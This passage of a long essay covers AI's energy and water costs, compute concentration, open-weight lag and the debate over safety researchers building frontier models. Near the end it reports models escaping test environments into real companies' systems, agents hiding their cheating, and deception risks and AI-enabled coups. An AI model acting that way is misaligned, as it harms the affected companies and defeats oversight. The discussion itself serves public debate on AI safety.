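Google's estimate of 0.03 grams of carbon emissions per prompt gives the company credit for the clean electricity it buys. In 2024 those purchases lowered its official emissions rate from 345 grams per kilowatt-hour to 94. Without that credit, a prompt would emit roughly 0.09 grams. Google's water figure of 0.26 millilitres per prompt covers cooling at the data centre but excludes water used by power stations. Mistral, a French developer, reported 45 millilitres for a typical answer from its assistant, but that figure came from a life-cycle assessment, which has a much wider scope.

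Suppose people send a billion such prompts a day. Over a year,

0.24 Wh × 10⁹ × 365 ≈ 88 gigawatt-hours (GWh)

The service would use as much electricity every five and a half days as GPT-3's training did in total. It would also evaporate about 95 million litres of water and emit about 11,000 tonnes of CO₂e by Google's accounting, or about 34,000 tonnes without the credit for clean energy.

This calculation, like many versions of it, is flawed because multiplying a median by the number of prompts doesn't give a total. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy and would pull up the mean. The median is suitable for describing a typical prompt, but calculating a total requires the mean. If 1% of the billion prompts each used a thousand times the usual energy, the median would still be 0.24 watt-hours, but the mean would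 be 2.64 watt-hours and the year's total about 960 GWh, eleven times the estimate based on the median.

Video generation, long reasoning and agentic work (in which a model carries out a task over many steps) use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body.

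### Training, use and the growing total

These heavier tasks largely determine whether using a model takes more energy than training it. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the ceiling for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, would take about 410 GWh at GPT-3's energy per operation, though newer chips should cut that severalfold. A billion plain text prompts a day would take more than four years to use 410 GWh, or about five months with the 1% of heavy tasks added.

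Patterson and colleagues cite two industry estimates from 2019 of how much machine-learning computing goes to running models rather than training them. Nvidia estimated 80–90% of the workload, and Amazon's cloud business estimated 90% of demand. Both companies were selling hardware or services for running models at the time, and neither figure covers today's long reasoning or the experiments that labs run before a final training run. But if training takes about 10% of the energy and running the model takes 90%, a training run that uses more energy can save energy overall. Doubling the training energy raises the total from 100 units to 110, but if the resulting model needs 20% less energy to run, the total falls to 92. Chinchilla shows how a model can need less energy to run. It has a quarter of Gopher's parameters, so it needs roughly a quarter of the arithmetic for each token it produces.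 People who object to scale on environmental grounds therefore have more reason to worry about how many parameters a model runs with than about how many tokens it was trained on.

The world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the global total, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. Their consumption had grown by 12% a year for five years, and in 2025 it rose by 17% to 485 TWh. The IEA expects it to reach about 950 TWh in 2030, which would be about 3% of the world's electricity and slightly more than Japan uses. Much of this goes to ordinary computing, such as storage and websites, but consumption at data centres that focus on AI rose by 50% in 2025 and should triple by 2030.

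During the same period AI became much more efficient. Google cut the energy used by its median prompt 33-fold in the year to May 2025, mostly by improving its models, and the IEA estimates that energy per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. Total energy use falls only if the number of tasks grows more slowly than efficiency. If energy per task fell tenfold while AI-focused data centres used 50% more energy, they must have done about 15 times as much work, measured in tasks of a constant kind. The main providers reported only three times as many active users, so much of the increase must have come from heavier tasks, more frequent use or training.

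Economists call this a rebound. William Stanley Jevons described it in 1865, after more efficient steam engines had made coal worth burning in more places and Britain burned more of it. Patterson and colleagues noted that cheaper training might likewise lead more people to train models.

A rebound doesn't always cancel the savings, though. In the 2010s the world's data centres increased their computing capacity by 550% and their energy use by only 6%. After those gains, Patterson and others forecast in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) that emissions from training would decline if the field adopted the best available practices. They showed that better model designs, chips, buildings and locations had cut the emissions of one training task 65-fold. Public figures don't separate training from other data-centre demand well enough to test the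 forecast, but total demand has clearly not levelled off.

A single AI data center can now draw as much power as a city. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which the research group Epoch AI updated in November, ranks New Carlisle, a site that Amazon runs for Anthropic, first at about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 follows at 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at 824. San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. At full capacity, New Carlisle's computers would use as much electricity in three and a half days as a billion median Gemini prompts a day would use in a year. The capacity figures are estimates, and about one in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4. They also measure how much power a site can draw, which may be more than it actually uses.

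### The price of entry

Training a large model costs far more in chips than in electricity. Strubell and colleagues listed cloud prices for the V100 chip from $0.74 an hour, if the provider may interrupt the job, to $2.48 on demand. At those prices, GPT-3's 3.55 million chip-hours would have cost between $2.6 million and $8.8 million. The electricity would have cost about $154,000 at the US average price they used. OpenAI will have paid a different price, but the proportions suggest that saving energy won't by itself make training affordable for a university.

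That expense has since grown far beyond what public research can match. The IEA reports that the largest technology companies' capital spending passed $400 billion in 2025 and expects it to rise by another 75% in 2026. Five companies now invest more than the whole world invests in oil and gas production. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The five largest planned sites it lists all belong to or serve Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta or SpaceXAI. Some of these companies depend on one another. For example, Anthropic uses Colossus 1, which belongs to SpaceXAI.

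*The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, measured how far universities had fallen behind companies. Companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. Their models had on average 29 times as many parameters as academic ones. About 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. The researchers who can study large models by building them are therefore mostly in companies. Academic work isn't necessarily less useful, since many good questions need only a small model.

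Strubell and colleagues warned in 2019 that researchers who had good ideas but lacked computing hardware would drop those ideas for cheaper ones, and that funding would go to groups that were already rich. They proposed a shared, publicly funded computing centre. Buying the hardware to develop the model in their case study would have cost about $145,000, roughly half the price of renting it on demand, and others could have used it afterwards.

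Meredith Whittaker, who worked at Google for over a decade and co-founded the AI Now Institute, argues in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021) that the AI boom of the 2010s owed less to new ideas than to data and computing power that a few companies already had. Once the field's most admired results required those resources, researchers needed the companies' permission, money or employment to produce them. The companies could then influence which questions researchers asked without forbidding any. Whittaker compares this with the US military's dominance of American science in the Cold War. On this view, a public research cloud could make universities more dependent on the same companies, because the government would probably rent it from them.

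This argument is strongest where research needs a company's cooperation. In a small example from 2019, outsiders misjudged the energy used by Google's architecture search, and only Google had the information to correct them. The argument is weaker as an account of motives. A researcher may work on large models because they are the most interesting ones available, and dependence on a company's machines doesn't establish that its staff reach conclusions that suit the company. Gebru and Mitchell criticised large models while working at Google, although both lost their jobs there.

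### How far open models reduce the gap

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run, study and alter the models. This weakens the argument about concentration, which would be overwhelming if only a few companies could have capable models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long the public waits for open models to match closed ones. For each open model, Raschka took its score on an index of benchmarks and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached that score.

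On December 3, 2026, the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot AI, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Llama 3.1 405B was already 71 days behind when its weights came out in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025.

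Other measurements give a longer lag. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post that drew on 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. The difference suggests that public tests make open models look closer to closed ones than they are, perhaps because developers tune models for those tests. All of these comparisons start from the day a closed model went on sale, and its maker may have had it for months by then.

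Even so, a lag of three to ten months is short enough to refute the claim that the public can't get models close to the frontier. Universities can now examine the inside of a model that is better than any a company had a year ago, but they can't easily host it. On its Kimi site, Moonshot puts K3.1 Pro in the "3T class", meaning roughly 3 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill the memory of about five servers, each with eight 80-gigabyte chips.

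Open weights do much less to change who can train a model. Moonshot and Amazon are large or very well-funded companies, and everyone else depends on the models that such companies choose to release. If they stopped, the lag would immediately start to grow. Published weights also don't include the training data, so researchers still can't check it to learn why a model links a dialect with crime. Whittaker's point about who sets the agenda therefore mostly holds, even though open weights disprove the claim that only the richest firms can use advanced AI.

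### Who bears the costs

Bender and colleagues' environmental argument was mainly about fairness. They asked whether people in the Maldives, which may be under water by 2100, or the 800,000 people affected by floods in Sudan should bear the environmental harm from ever larger English models when nobody was building similar models for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

Patterson and colleagues defended GShard-600B, which translates 100 languages into English and brought the greatest gains for languages with little text online, such as Yoruba. They estimated that 2 billion people might use it, in which case training emitted less per user than sending a text message. This is a fair reply to the claim that large models serve only English speakers. It's a weaker defence of large models in general, because dividing emissions by the number of users leaves out people who bear the effects but never use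 the system. GShard-600B also needed only 24 MWh to train, so it's a poor guide to the energy use of the sites on Epoch's list.

The two sides also disagree about how far clean electricity resolves the problem. Strubell and colleagues pointed out that renewable energy is limited and might be better used to power a family's home than a neural network. Patterson and colleagues replied that Google's long-term contracts pay for wind and solar farms that wouldn't otherwise exist, so its use doesn't push others onto dirtier power. That depends on how quickly companies can build those farms. The IEA reports that American developers are planning their own gas-fired plants because of long waits for grid connections, and that 15–27 gigawatts of on-site gas may power data centres by 2030.

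Emissions from data centres are noticeable but not large for the global climate. The IEA expects them to double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of the electricity sector's total. It also estimates that known uses of AI could save 3% of the world's final energy consumption by then, but only if industries remove the barriers to adopting them, which they mostly haven't done so far.

The local effects may matter more to nearby residents, who may use the resulting models no more than anyone else does. A data centre can raise electricity prices where supply is tight and new power lines are needed, or lower them where power plants stand idle and a steady customer helps cover fixed costs. Regulators decide who pays for the new lines, and the IEA recommends tariffs that share the cost fairly. Data centres can also use local water for cooling. Google says it will cool new sites with air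 where water is scarce, but it uses water elsewhere because that saves electricity.

### Concentration and catastrophic risk

Existential-safety researchers see some advantages in having only these few companies build large models. A government can inspect five developers more easily than five hundred, and a training site that draws as much power as San Diego is hard to hide. Epoch learns of sites from company announcements, news reports and other sources, then studies them using satellite images and permits, and sometimes estimates their power from the visible cooling equipment. Competition is another reason to prefer fewer developers. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that race to build the first very powerful AI and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. In their model, adding teams could make a disaster more likely,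 because each team had more reason to skip precautions.

From this point of view, a short open-weight lag is worrying. If a closed model acquires a dangerous ability, its maker can restrict access or withdraw it, but within months a comparable open model may be on thousands of hard drives, where nobody can recall it. Although a short lag looks to universities like a way out of dependence, these researchers see it as limited time to prepare before dangerous abilities spread.

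*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers what the winner of the race might do afterwards, which the race model leaves out. People who seized power in the past needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. A group that controlled sufficiently capable AI might not need them. The fewer companies have such systems, and the further ahead those companies are, the fewer people would have to agree to the attempt. This concern is close to Whittaker's worry about unaccountable companies, though it is about a hypothetical future and Whittaker was writing about research in 2021. Existential-safety researchers also face a trade-off, because concentrating AI in fewer companies makes it easier to supervise but gives those companies more power to resist supervision.

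## Why catastrophic-risk researchers build large models

Researchers who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe have an obvious reason not to help build it. Many joined the scaling labs anyway, and their explanations mostly come down to the same argument:

1. Training at greater scale reliably makes models more capable.
2. If careful developers hold back, less careful ones will build the most capable models anyway.
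3. The worst dangers, and some of the remedies, appear only in very capable models.
4. People who want to prevent those dangers therefore need very capable models to work on.

The moral case for building these models depends mainly on the claim about less careful developers, because if that claim is false, these researchers are helping to create the danger they want to study. The conclusion also doesn't justify everything the labs do, since researchers could need such models without needing to sell them or to be ahead of everyone else.

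### Four reasons and a trade-off

In its 2023 essay on safety, Anthropic gave four reasons for working on frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general capability. First, the most serious problems may arise only in systems near human level, such as a model that understands its situation well enough to deceive its testers. Second, some safety methods work only on large models. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, and in debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. Researchers can't test these methods on a model that can't follow the principles or make a case. Third, researchers need to know how methods and problems change as models grow, so they have to include the largest models in their measurements. Fourth, if large models turn out to be very dangerous, someone will have to convince the rest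 of the world, and Anthropic expects that only experiments on large models can supply the evidence.

According to the essay, researchers who study a model's internals or change its training need the model itself, so paying for access to another company's model isn't enough.

Anthropic admits that this forces a difficult trade-off. Safety research could speed up the spread of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers with models far behind the frontier and slow work that Anthropic considers vital. The essay calls this a balancing act but gives no rule for deciding when the risks outweigh the benefits. In it, Anthropic promised to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability only if safety standards could be met, though it later dropped its pledge to pause.

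In *The Checklist* (2024), the leader of a technical safety group at Anthropic calls staying close to the frontier, subject to safety constraints, "perhaps our top priority" for the period before AI can do every job that people can do remotely. If the company can't find enough compute, botches a major training run or misses an important new method, it will lose most of its opportunity to contribute. The author speaks only for themselves and expects most colleagues to disagree with at least a few major points. Still, on this view a failed training run is a setback for safety, which makes it hard for a safety researcher to object to the company's commercial goals.

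### Form, meaning and ability

Some ethics researchers reject the first premise. They think larger models have become better at passing tests without acquiring the abilities the tests should measure. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the theoretical case in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). A language pairs forms, such as sounds or marks on a page, with meanings. Bender and Koller argue that a model trained only on text can't learn this pairing, however much text it processes, because it receives only the forms.

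"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning, and illustrates this with a thought experiment. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which words tend to follow which, and eventually starts answering one islander in the other's place. It manages small talk well. But when the islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words with actual bears or sticks.

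In 2021, Bender and colleagues also cited experiments in which researchers removed accidental clues from test questions. In one, from 2019, Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao found that BERT scored 77% on a test of reasoning about arguments, almost as high as untrained people. It had relied on words such as "not" that happened to go with the right answers. When Niven and Kao rebalanced the questions so that these words no longer helped, the score fell to about chance. Bender and her colleagues asked whether anyone can learn how to build a machine that understands language from a model that can "cheat its way through tests".

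This argument combines two claims, that the model doesn't understand and that it can't do the task. The octopus example connects them, since the octopus's ignorance of bears is supposed to make its advice useless. But a model can do some tasks without understanding them. Bender and her colleagues accept that language models succeed at tasks that can be done by manipulating form, though the theory doesn't specify which tasks those are. They also quote the computer scientist Karen Spärck Jones, who noted that researchers can give up on theoretical insight and treat language models as "just some convenient technology". The more tasks such technology can do, the less we can infer about its abilities from the claim that it doesn't understand.

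Chatbots now answer the question about the bear sensibly, but that alone proves little because they were trained on a lot of writing about bears, while the octopus had only overheard two people's messages. A better test is a problem whose answer nobody had written down.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents a faster algorithm for 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and decades of work had improved on it only by factors that grow more slowly than any power of n. Many researchers adopted the hypothesis that nothing much better was possible and used it to argue that other problems were hard too. The new algorithm takes about n^1.9992 steps, which refutes the hypothesis. A related algorithm finds the shortest routes between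 all pairs of points in a network of n points in about n^2.9995 steps, where the best earlier methods needed close to n³.

Anthropic's Claude discovered the algorithm. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, computer scientists at Columbia and MIT, then simplified, strengthened and extended it. It adapts a 1982 method for multiplying tables of numbers, doing only the work needed for a few chosen entries in the result instead of computing them all. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other formulas and failed. Researchers had already shown how to convert 3SUM and many other problems into this kind of multiplication, to argue that the multiplication must be hard. The multiplication turned out to be easier than expected, so the same conversions made those problems easier too.

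The improvement has no practical use by itself. For a list of a million numbers, n^1.9992 is only about 1% smaller than n², and overhead would outweigh the difference. But the result is very hard to explain as cheating, because the published literature contained the ingredients but not the answer. Claude also verified the main results in Lean, a proof checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows, so an accidental clue or plausible-sounding writing would not have helped.

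The result refutes the idea that large language models succeed only where a test has loopholes. A philosopher can still hold that Claude found the algorithm without understanding what it meant, but that claim no longer implies much about what Claude will fail to do. Someone worried about catastrophe has little need to settle whether Claude understands mathematics, since a model that can break into a company's network is dangerous whether or not it understands what a company is. The ethics researchers' concern about readers who trust fluent text also remains valid.

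The result also does not show that scale alone produces such ability. Bender and Koller's argument was about models that learn only from form. Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for programs that run or answers that are verified as correct. These rewards provide a different kind of information from more text. The argument might therefore be right about the systems it describes, but anyone who relied on it in 2021 to predict that large language models would soon stop improving was wrong.

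Models perform much worse on ordinary office work. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Its staff graded the results by the standards they apply to one another. In October, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). Hong's November update, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), put Claude Fable 5.2 at 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 65%. None of the six models in the update met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

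Hong and colleagues explain why benchmarks can make models look more capable. Benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to grade and often compare models with earlier models rather than with people, and developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on the tests. The difference in how easily tasks can be graded probably also explains how a model can solve a decades-old problem in mathematics and still write a mediocre article. A proof checker can easily reject a thousand bad attempts, but no program can reliably judge whether an article has found the important point. So the first premise holds best where success is easy to check. On other tasks, including much of the work of making AI safe, models are improving but still fall short of a competent employee.

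### Whether others would have scaled anyway

Some critics who share the labs' fear of catastrophe object that safety-minded researchers helped start the race they now give as a reason for taking part. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, co-led the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao reports that Amodei wanted OpenAI to scale up as fast as possible but delay release, to give it time to make its models safe before rivals caught up. Some colleagues preferred smaller steps. The team also published its scaling laws and a detailed account of GPT-3, which showed those rivals how to build similar models.

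Hao concludes that no other company was ready to spend so heavily until ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Jeff Dean, then Google's head of research, proposed pooling the company's computing power to train one giant model, but its leaders didn't agree until ChatGPT alarmed them. Chinese investors also held back until then.

The record of published models is more mixed. Other companies were already scaling, but in smaller steps than OpenAI. Bender and colleagues list an 8.3-billion-parameter model from Nvidia in 2019 and one from Microsoft in 2020 that was about twice as large, at 17 billion. GPT-3 was then about ten times the size of Microsoft's model, at 175 billion. Google's Switch-C and DeepMind's Gopher also came before ChatGPT. Other companies would therefore probably have built large models without the founders of Anthropic, but perhaps a few years later. Losing those years is serious for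 people who believe that the world needs time to prepare.

By 2026 the claim about rivals had become much stronger. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Chinese developers would keep building large models if Anthropic stopped, and open models are close behind the best closed ones. But the claim is true partly because people acted on it when it was less true, and it will stay true as long as each company treats the others' plans as fixed.

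When Anthropic posted its essay on LessWrong in 2023, commenters argued about how much the company had added to the AI race. Anthropic says it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and released it only after the gap with public models had narrowed. Several commenters credited it for holding back a product that would have attracted money and attention. One replied that OpenAI's staff had learned what Claude could do, and guessed, with about 30% confidence, that a demonstration had prompted them to build ChatGPT. No public evidence supports that guess, but it illustrates a difficulty with building a model and keeping it private, because learning that something is possible already gives competitors much of the information they need.

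Another commenter pointed out that a harmful model can get built even if every group is honest and careful. If scaling does more harm than good, and ten groups each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding the opposite, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The group that builds the model will tend to be the one that erred most towards optimism. To correct for this, a lab would have to look beyond its own reasons and give weight to the fact that others with similar information decided against building the model.

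In their replies, the labs emphasise influence. *The Checklist* argues that a company that stays at or near the frontier while being demonstrably safe can show that strong precautions are practical, and so set expectations for the whole industry. A company that fell behind would have no such effect. This argument is reasonable if a company can take strong precautions and still keep up with the leaders. If it can't, it must give up either the precautions or its position, and *The Checklist* gives keeping that position very high priority.

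The labs also say they would accept a slowdown that applied to everyone. In July 2026, Amodei, Pachocki and senior researchers at Meta and Google DeepMind signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if necessary (Fortune, 2026). By September, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had signed it (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). Pachocki has also called for voluntary steps to slow down and for binding rules. Asking for rules that bind rivals is consistent if the only obstacle to caution is that rivals would take advantage of it. But signing the statement hasn't slowed development. In late August, while OpenAI and Anthropic were both investigating unauthorised actions by their models, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than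 its best public one.

### What small models can teach

A second objection is that much useful safety research doesn't need the largest models, and some of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own work. Its researchers trace the calculations that produce a model's answers. They made early progress on small language models, where they found a mechanism that seems to account for much of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. Small models are also safer and cheaper for studying deception, which the company planned to train deliberately into models too weak to do serious harm. It ruled out doing this with dangerous models.

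Researchers can't answer every question by studying small models, however. If Ganguli and colleagues had tested only models below 22 billion parameters, they might have concluded that asking a model to avoid stereotypes doesn't work. Others have since disputed that threshold, which shows how hard it is to tell whether a small model lacks an ability or researchers have prompted it poorly. A lab that studied only small models would have to guess how its findings apply to larger ones.

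Besides using a small model or training a new frontier model, researchers could study large models that already existed. One commenter on LessWrong proposed that Anthropic stop scaling and try to work out exactly how abilities had emerged between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Researchers had seen models go from almost no success at adding three-digit numbers to about 80% after a slight increase in size. If nobody could explain a harmless jump like that, the commenter saw no reason to trust anyone to predict a dangerous one. In 2026, another commenter called this a missed opportunity. New abilities are now vaguer than adding three-digit numbers, so researchers have more trouble defining what has changed, let alone explaining it.

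Open weights have also weakened the case that safety researchers must train frontier models themselves. An open model a few months behind the frontier is recent enough for most research on how models work or how to supervise them. But researchers can't use it to test a new model before its release, or to discover a danger that appears first in a lab's unreleased systems. Those tasks require the lab's cooperation, which governments could demand on behalf of outsiders. They don't require every safety researcher to join the lab, nor do they justify training the next model sooner.

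### Dangers that arrive suddenly

Anthropic's approach is to try a safety method, see where it fails and improve it. An employee summarised this on LessWrong as trying the dumbest solution first, then the second dumbest. This approach works well if early failures are small and visible, but badly if a model behaves well in every test until it can do irreparable harm.

In its essay, Anthropic divides the future into optimistic scenarios, where existing methods are nearly good enough, intermediate ones, where safety is achievable but takes a great deal of work, and pessimistic ones, where nobody can control a system more intelligent than people. It warns that the worst pessimistic scenarios may look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. A model that passes a hard test for deception may be honest, or it may be deceptive and good enough to pass. Anthropic mainly hopes to tell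 these apart by reading the model's internal calculations, which it describes as very difficult.

Anthropic staff gave two further replies on LessWrong. One was that change is usually less sudden than it looks, because even abrupt gains tend to take place over a tenfold increase in compute. They acknowledged exceptions and didn't rule out much faster changes. Gradual change is reassuring only if developers scale in small enough steps. Anthropic estimated that GPT-3 took about 250 times as much compute as GPT-2, so an ability that develops over a tenfold increase could have started and finished developing between the two.

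The other reply was that researchers can look for early, clumsy versions of the problem, since a model may try to deceive people before it is good at it. They can also deliberately supervise a weak model too loosely, see whether it misbehaves, and measure how this changes with the model's ability and the amount of supervision. If the dangerous behaviour develops gradually, they may be able to predict where it will appear in stronger models.

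An Anthropic employee also described the company's collective view as close to an even spread across the range of difficulty. The employee wrote that a roughly 33% chance of the pessimistic scenario would be terrifying, and that nobody should create a potentially catastrophic system without very compelling evidence against that scenario. Critics asked why, then, the company kept scaling. One complained that an even spread lets Anthropic justify scaling whatever happens, because scaling helps research in the easier scenarios and supplies the evidence for an alarm in the worst one.

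Suppose the pessimistic scenario has a probability of one third, and frontier safety work raises the chance of a good outcome by 10 percentage points in the other scenarios. The overall gain is two thirds of 10, or about 6.7 points. In the pessimistic scenario, the only good outcome is that everybody stops in time. If the same work speeds up the race and lowers the chance of stopping in time by more than 20 points, the loss exceeds the gain. Nobody has measured either effect. Whether people favour a lab's work will depend on how much they think the lab adds to the race, even if they agree about how hard the technical problem is.

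Both sides could cite events from 2026. During tests, models from several developers broke out of secure environments and into real companies' systems, although nobody had asked them to. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told the UN Security Council in September about agents that coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide their cheating. These incidents weren't catastrophic, and researchers noticed them, which fits the view that warnings come before disasters. But the developers hadn't prevented them, and the models did the damage during safety tests, so the labs lacked the safe place to test that learning by trial requires.

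Company executives reply that more powerful models also seem better at doing what users want most of the time, as Nolan reported, though they can do more harm when they don't. Both OpenAI and Anthropic also hope that capable models will help make their successors safe. The plan in *The Checklist* includes a stage in which AI systems do much of the researchers' "homework". Epoch's results are a reason for caution. A model that settles for its first idea and overrates its own output could produce a lot of flawed safety research without detecting the errors, and overworked people would have to catch them.

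### Resignations and appeals in 2026

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research on training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Nolan reports that Coxon accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. He said that OpenAI's staff had not really taken in what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had, but were racing to build superintelligence first because they believed no rival would be as responsible. Coxon was rejecting the argument about less careful developers after working among people who believed it. He left two months before his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so he gave up a financial interest in the company's success.

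Two senior colleagues publicly agreed with parts of the criticism and stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Hubinger thought the company was trying its best but had no plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that developers keep building because of both commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that existing methods only nudge models towards better behaviour. Anthropic was then preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. The four-step argument leaves out commercial pressure, which would push the company to scale even if every premise were false.

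A commentary in Fortune (2026) objected that Coxon had named no irresponsible leaders, released no internal documents and proposed no law. This matters for the charge that Anthropic behaves irresponsibly, which outsiders can't easily check, but much less for the claim that nobody knows how to control superintelligence, because the head of that research at Anthropic confirmed it. The Next Web, in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, described the situation as a trap. People at the labs believe in the danger but don't think they can stop it alone, since if they stopped, the least worried developers would lead the field.

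Before Coxon resigned, the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma had left Anthropic in February, writing of how hard it was to let "our values govern our actions" (CNN, 2026). Anthropic thanked Sharma and noted that he had not been its head of safety. An analysis in Fortune (2026) counted Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated departure or mass statement from the frontier labs since 2023.

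In an open letter in the newsletter Transformer on October 8, Bengio (2026) asked researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier companies too. He granted that they had real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that the public doesn't have. But he argued that their work wasn't slowing the race enough, partly because safety efforts can conflict with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected the argument that America must get ahead of China and each company's claim that only it would behave morally, saying that no company is prepared to build such AI safely.

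Bengio also said that for years he had played down colleagues' warnings because he wanted to continue the work he loved, which he now calls motivated reasoning. In his letter he argues from experience and does not estimate what would happen if people took his advice. If the most worried researchers left, the labs might lose the staff most likely to report a problem or oppose a release, but if they stayed, their reputations might make a dangerous project look responsible. Which effect is larger probably depends on the person. Someone who can delay a release has more reason to stay than someone whose research mainly makes the product easier to sell.

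Like the labs, Bengio has an organisation to staff. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal that aims to build AI that won't scheme against people and will follow their safety instructions. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it, and Bengio says it plans to secure billions more. So he still hopes to build advanced AI. He thinks an organisation without shareholders can choose a safer design and take the time to get it right. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI with a less specific version of the same hope.

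### Two separate cases against scaling

Coxon and Bengio want the labs to slow down, as the ethics researchers who criticised model size did in 2021, but for almost opposite reasons. Coxon and Bengio believe that scaling works and fear that it will soon produce systems people can't control, so a more impressive result in mathematics will worry them more. Bender and her colleagues thought such results distracted people from the problems with large models and tempted them to see understanding where there was none. Coxon would have had less reason to leave his job if size brought little real ability, as Bender and her colleagues expected.

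The two groups would also judge the same model differently. A small model that was trained on carefully documented text with clean electricity, but could break into hospitals' computers without help, would alarm Coxon and Bengio. It would still meet most of the recommendations in the 2021 paper, though not the one about thinking through possible failures. An enormous model that consumes a city's worth of power and repeats the prejudices of its training data, but can't plan more than two steps ahead, would have the problems Bender and her colleagues warned about and give Coxon and Bengio little reason for alarm.

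## Review of research before publication

The two groups also want opposite things from review before publication. Ethics researchers mostly fear that a company will block too much, because a finding that large models do harm is bad for a business that sells them. They want review to protect critical findings from the employer. Existential-safety researchers mostly fear that a company will let too much through. A paper may describe a dangerous technique or a cheaper way to train models, and nobody can take it back once rivals have read it, so these researchers want review to keep such findings from spreading.

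In principle, a company could publish evidence that its models are biased and still withhold dangerous findings, since evidence of bias rarely helps anyone build a stronger model. But withholding findings requires someone with the authority to stop a paper, and that person can also stop papers that would only embarrass the company.

### The dispute over *Stochastic Parrots*

In September 2020, Gebru asked Bender whether she had written anything on the ethics of large language models, and they decided to write a paper with several colleagues. Simonite (2021) reports in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that nobody expected trouble. The paper reviewed existing studies, and Mitchell thought it would seem boring. Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, heard about it in October and replied that he "would definitely learn from reading it".

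Gebru submitted the paper for internal review on October 7 and received approval a day later, as Vice's *Google's firing of an ethics researcher shows the limits* reported. VentureBeat's *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* (2020) dates the first approval to September. The paper then went to FAccT, the fairness conference. In November an executive, Megan Kacholia, called Gebru to a meeting at a few hours' notice and told her to retract the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it by November 27, the day after Thanksgiving.

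Kacholia gave Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio (Yoshua's brother), a list of objections and told him to read it to Gebru but not send it. According to Gebru, the objections were that the paper treated its topics "casually" and was too bleak, and that Google had engineered its own language models to avoid the problems described. The list included no specific edits. Gebru wrote a six-page response asking how to revise the paper.

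On December 1 Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process. If Google refused, she would leave once her team could manage without her. The next evening Kacholia rejected the offer and ended her employment at once, citing a second email in which Gebru had accused the company of "silencing marginalized voices".

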